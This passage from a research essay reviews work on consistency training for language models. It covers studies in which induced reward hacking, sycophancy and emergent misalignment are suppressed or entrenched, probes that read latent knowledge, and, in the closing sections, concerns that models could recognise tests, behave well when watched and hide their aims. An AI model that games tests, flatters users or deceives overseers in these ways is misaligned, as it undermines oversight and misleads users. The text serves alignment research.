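Two answers and a rule are enough to detect a contradiction, but repairing it also requires deciding which answer to change. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaces its probabilities with the ones the bettor would choose. In the example, 60% for the event and 60% for its negation become 50% each. Taken together, the new forecasts are better whatever happens, and the sure profit measures the improvement. But if 60% was a good forecast for the event and the mistake was in the answer about its negation, a user who asks only about the event gets a worse forecast after the repair.

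The system became more coherent on the checks it used for repairs, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or make more accurate forecasts. Repaired answers can still fail the same check that was used to repair them. Suppose the model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to a question, a paraphrase of it and a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If the system repairs each of the first two answers by comparing it with the next wording, they become about 55% and 65%, which are as far apart as before. Repeating the process narrows such gaps but requires many more questions. As with Salla and colleagues' solver, the repairs don't change the model itself.

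A developer could try to train the contradictions away by using the incoherence score as φ and penalising the model for it. Paleka and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. They warn that a model could learn to pass some checks, such as those for negation and paraphrase, by always answering 50%.

One proposed safeguard is to train a second model to find questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. This would combine automatic checks with the adversarial search of debate, and it could find contradictions between prompts that the developer had not thought to group together. But the second model might score well by pairing questions whose answers don't have to agree. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic similarly learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. Paleka and colleagues already use a language model to reject faulty groups of questions, such as a supposed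 negation that isn't one. Adversarial training would test that filter much harder, because the second model would be rewarded for getting faulty groups past it.

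## When consistent answers are wrong

Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, so it can strengthen a mistake the model makes consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested when this happens. They gave 108 models a fault, applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs, and measured the fault before and after.

### Four faults and seven methods

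The researchers started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies of them to show one of four faults:

- Reward hacking is scoring well on a test without doing the task, for instance by writing code that simply contains the expected outputs.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on subtly risky financial advice.
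- A spurious correlation is a shortcut that happens to work on the training data. These models learned to treat restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.
- Sycophancy came from about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

The running example about 56 and 21 comes from these experiments.

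In five of the methods, the model produces its own training answers. Self-confidence generates three responses and keeps the one with the highest average probability under the model. Diverse decoding generates three responses in different ways, and a small ranking model picks one. Multi-view consistency keeps a plain answer only if it matches the model's answer in at least one other format. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer and improves it. In self-rewarding, the model grades its answer from 0 to 5 and includes the grade in the training text. The other two methods, BCT and ACT, train a model to treat a wrapped prompt like the clean one.

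The last three columns of the table give the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Five self-labelling methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
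| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually decreased, but sycophancy usually didn't. Results varied widely between runs. For example, diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. Africa and Mani therefore rely mainly on the share of runs in which a fault decreased.

### Stable and brittle faults

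Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change or disappear when the prompt or sampling changes, and amplifies stable ones. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing at test cases, while their sycophantic models followed one template of validation and praise. Consistency training therefore has little agreement to reinforce among the reward-hacking answers, but a great deal among the sycophantic ones, which all tell the user they are right.

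To test this, the researchers had a small and a large Llama model answer the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' responses was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model under different prompts.

Model size also matters. In the ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment always fell, but reward hacking always rose, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack rewards more coherently, which would make the fault stable. This explanation fits their account, but they proposed it after seeing the result. To use the account as a warning, a developer would need to measure a fault's stability before training.

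### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Some consistency methods generate several candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a response with score $s$ shows the fault, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the highest score among $k$ candidates. Then

$$P(\text{the selected response shows the fault}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S_{(k)})\big]$$

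The highest-scoring of several responses tends to score higher than a single response would. Selecting it therefore makes the fault more common if high-scoring responses show the fault more often than low-scoring ones, and less common if they show it less often. In the first case, adding candidates never weakens the effect.

Suppose a model accepts 14 in 60% of the higher-scoring half of its replies and 40% of the lower-scoring half, so it accepts 14 in half of its replies overall. The best of three random replies comes from the lower half only if all three do, which happens one time in eight, so the best reply accepts 14 in 57.5% of cases. With more replies to choose from, this rate can approach 60% but not reach it.

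In most of the experiments, however, scores were only weakly related to the fault. Its probability usually differed by less than ten points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses, which is too little to explain the largest changes. Choosing among more candidates didn't reliably help either. Three methods reduced reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B by 15 to 22 points with only one candidate, when there was nothing to choose between, but by only 7 to 10 points with 16 candidates.

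Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to the training answers as a whole, which differ from the model's usual output whichever candidate wins. The source of the answers mattered more than their quality. When the researchers replaced half of the training answers for the reward-hacking models with answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the average reduction shrank from 24.9 points to 2.4.

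One control, greedy self-training, fine-tunes a model on its single most likely response to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so training on a model's own answers can reduce both faults without any consistency check. Sycophancy barely changed on average (−0.7 points), whereas it rose by about four points under the five self-labelling methods, which suggests that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise.

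The evidence for that last step is weak. In direct comparisons, only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy more than the control by a statistically significant margin. The control reduced sycophancy in only 30% of runs. It always used the most likely response, while most of the other methods sampled at random, so the sampling could explain part of the difference.

Another test is closer to ordinary preference tuning. The researchers had a separate, publicly available reward model choose the best of several responses, then fine-tuned on the chosen responses, a common step in developing chatbots. Sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, but the average increase was small, at 1.5 points.

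### Why BCT and ACT had succeeded before

BCT and ACT made models less sycophantic in Irpan and colleagues' experiments but more sycophantic in Africa and Mani's. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models usually gave sound answers to clean prompts, so the training copied good behaviour to the wrapped prompts. Their own models were already systematically sycophantic and often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts.

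This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in the published example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. A general loss of ability may also have contributed. After BCT and ACT, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, compared with 52% to 53% after the other methods. A model that can no longer do the arithmetic may accept the user's answer. Such a loss would also make the large reductions in reward hacking less impressive, since gaming a test takes some skill.

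Instruction-tuned models showed almost none of the increase in sycophancy. The five self-labelling methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but changed it by −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise across all five smaller models was about four points, nearly all of it from the base Llama model. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with preventing the rise in the instruction-tuned version, but that version was also trained on example responses, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

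The faults were also artificial, each induced by fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that faults that arise in ordinary training may behave differently. They advise developers to reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards. This advice would matter most to a developer who applies consistency training to a base model before any preference tuning.

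### Many false pictures are consistent

Even in a model with no induced fault, consistency can't show which answers are true. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about logically independent facts. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and each can be extended to matching answers about paraphrases, negations and combinations of the facts. A consistency function φ gives all 1,024 the same perfect score, although only one is right. Additional logical checks would catch a model that contradicts itself, but they would not rule out any of the 1,024 sets.

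People can also be consistent and wrong. Wen and colleagues had five annotators compare pairs of items on a task that language models do far better than people. The annotators never broke the rule that if A beats B, B doesn't beat A, but their judgements on the test questions were only 60% accurate.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped that consistency could nevertheless reveal what a model knows. Their method trains a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The probe reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". If its two outputs are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises the average of

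$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first part is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second part prevents the probe from satisfying this rule by always answering 0.5. Training uses no correct answers, because Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistent structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss with any way of sorting the questions into two groups. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1 - h$ for the "No" version makes both parts of the loss zero. They also proved that, after a small correction to the formula, any probe can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers with exactly the same loss.

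The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers therefore tested the method on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

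In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and therefore always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers on that topic but classified texts on other topics well. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Adding more consistency rules would probably keep a method from picking out "Banana" instead of the truth. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that it would still be hard to distinguish the model's own knowledge from other people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent. Representing many political, cultural and superstitious beliefs helps a model predict text from the web. The researchers caution that their probes may have detected only whether Alice's stated opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, and not her beliefs.

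These probes read a model's activations without changing the model, so the experiments don't show what training on φ would do to its answers. The theoretical point still applies, because the proofs depend on the consistency rule rather than on how the probe works.

Newer methods have similar problems. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of extracting true answers without labels, including a method similar to Wen and colleagues' label search that needs less computation. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining these methods with training on easy questions that had known answers helped only partly, and no method was reliable.

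### Trivial solutions

Some consistent answers are also useless, such as replying "it depends" to every question.

Models have found such solutions when researchers rewarded each answer for matching the majority of the model's own answers to the same problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), extended training of this kind made the reward jump while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This reward compares answers to a single prompt, but a model that always gives the same answer would also be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

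A less obvious failure is that the model settles on a wrong answer because it already gives that answer most often. If a model gives the wrong answer, 14, in 60% of its replies and 7 in the rest, rewarding the majority answer pushes it towards 14. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging variety doesn't correct this if it treats all answers alike. The model may still sometimes answer 7, but 14 remains more common.

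Majority rewards can still work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why they often track rewards based on verified answers even though some votes are wrong. Its explanation is that the errors can largely cancel out if they don't share a common component across a batch of problems. According to the paper, though, it is still unsettled when training without labels works. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs could improve models with extensive earlier training in the subject. A small Llama model failed with such rewards until the researchers gave it more training on mathematics and on written-out reasoning.

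Pres and colleagues propose two safeguards. The first keeps the ordinary reward alongside φ, so that helpful and specific answers still score well. The second adds consistency training at the end and penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The ordinary reward has to be strong enough. Suppose a definite answer earns $h$ points more than a hedge, two definite answers contradict each other with probability $c$, and a contradiction costs $\lambda$ points. The model does better by hedging on both questions when

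$$\lambda c > 2h$$

If $h$ is 1 and definite answers contradict each other 30% of the time, hedging earns more reward than answering definitely once $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.7. A developer who increases the penalty for contradictions must therefore also increase the reward for definite answers.

The penalty for drift should help prevent the fixed-answer failure, because the collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* coincided with a sudden rise in divergence from the starting model. It offers less protection when the majority answer is wrong, because a model that already answers 14 most often doesn't have to change much to give that answer every time.

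### Differences worth keeping

Two users who ask the same question sometimes need different answers. If one user takes blood thinners and another doesn't, a model should not give them the same advice about ibuprofen. Consistency training that treated the medication as an irrelevant cue would teach the model to give both users the same advice, which could harm the one taking blood thinners. In a milder form of this problem, Gupta and colleagues found that training a model to ignore wrong suggestions also made it ignore correct ones.

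Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training may cause "harmful rigidity" on tasks that need flexibility, and say experiments are needed to find out when it does. They add that some loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if the model can explain its behaviour consistently, since people could then rely on it in high-stakes work for which current systems are too opaque.

To handle differences in values, they make φ depend on each user's stated values. When two groups' principles conflict, φ also requires that an answer for one group not satisfy the other's principles. This prevents the model from giving everyone the same average answer, but it could also penalise a good compromise. Suppose one group wants advice to state the risks and another wants it to end with a clear recommendation. If the judge decides that these principles conflict, an answer that does both will lose points because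 it satisfies both groups.

The proposal therefore depends on a judge that can identify which differences matter. Pres and colleagues think current language models could do this, because judging whether two answers fit together is usually easier than writing a consistent answer. That seems reasonable for a contradiction about arithmetic, but less certain for medical advice, where the judge must identify relevant details such as the use of blood thinners.

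### Pressure towards a self-model

Strong consistency training could also lead a model to form a picture of itself, which would help it recognise tests. According to Pres and colleagues, a model that must describe and repeat its behaviour in many settings could learn each match between behaviour and description separately, but a more compact solution is to represent what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it over time.

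This would be most dangerous in a model that behaves coherently but unsafely. Such a model might plan further ahead, behave well when observed and pursue other aims elsewhere. A commenter on the forum post *LLM coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* argues more broadly that future AI systems are dangerous largely because they will be coherent. The commenter would use coherence training to study dangerous models in advance, but probably not to fix faults in systems that people use.

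Pres and colleagues reply that consistent behaviour doesn't strictly require a self-model, and that agency isn't harmful in itself. They still consider it essential to test models for deception and for awareness of being tested. But a model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully "might simply report its deceptive intent", and deception should be harder to sustain if developers check consistency across many different situations.

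That reply depends on self-reports being faithful, but a stable self-report can be unfaithful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and found the predictions stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers varied the style of the question about sycophancy, the models either denied it completely or admitted to nearly the same amount in every condition, so their answers didn't indicate when they would actually be sycophantic. Training on φ could improve such reports, as Self-CTRL did for rules about refusals, but only for behaviour that the developer compares with the description.

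Pres and colleagues also warn against using human approval to decide whether an explanation is consistent with behaviour. People can find a false explanation persuasive, so a φ learned from their feedback could reward the same faults as ordinary preference tuning. In their experiments on induced faults, Africa and Mani did not examine scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers, but they expect it to be a coherent fault, like sycophancy.
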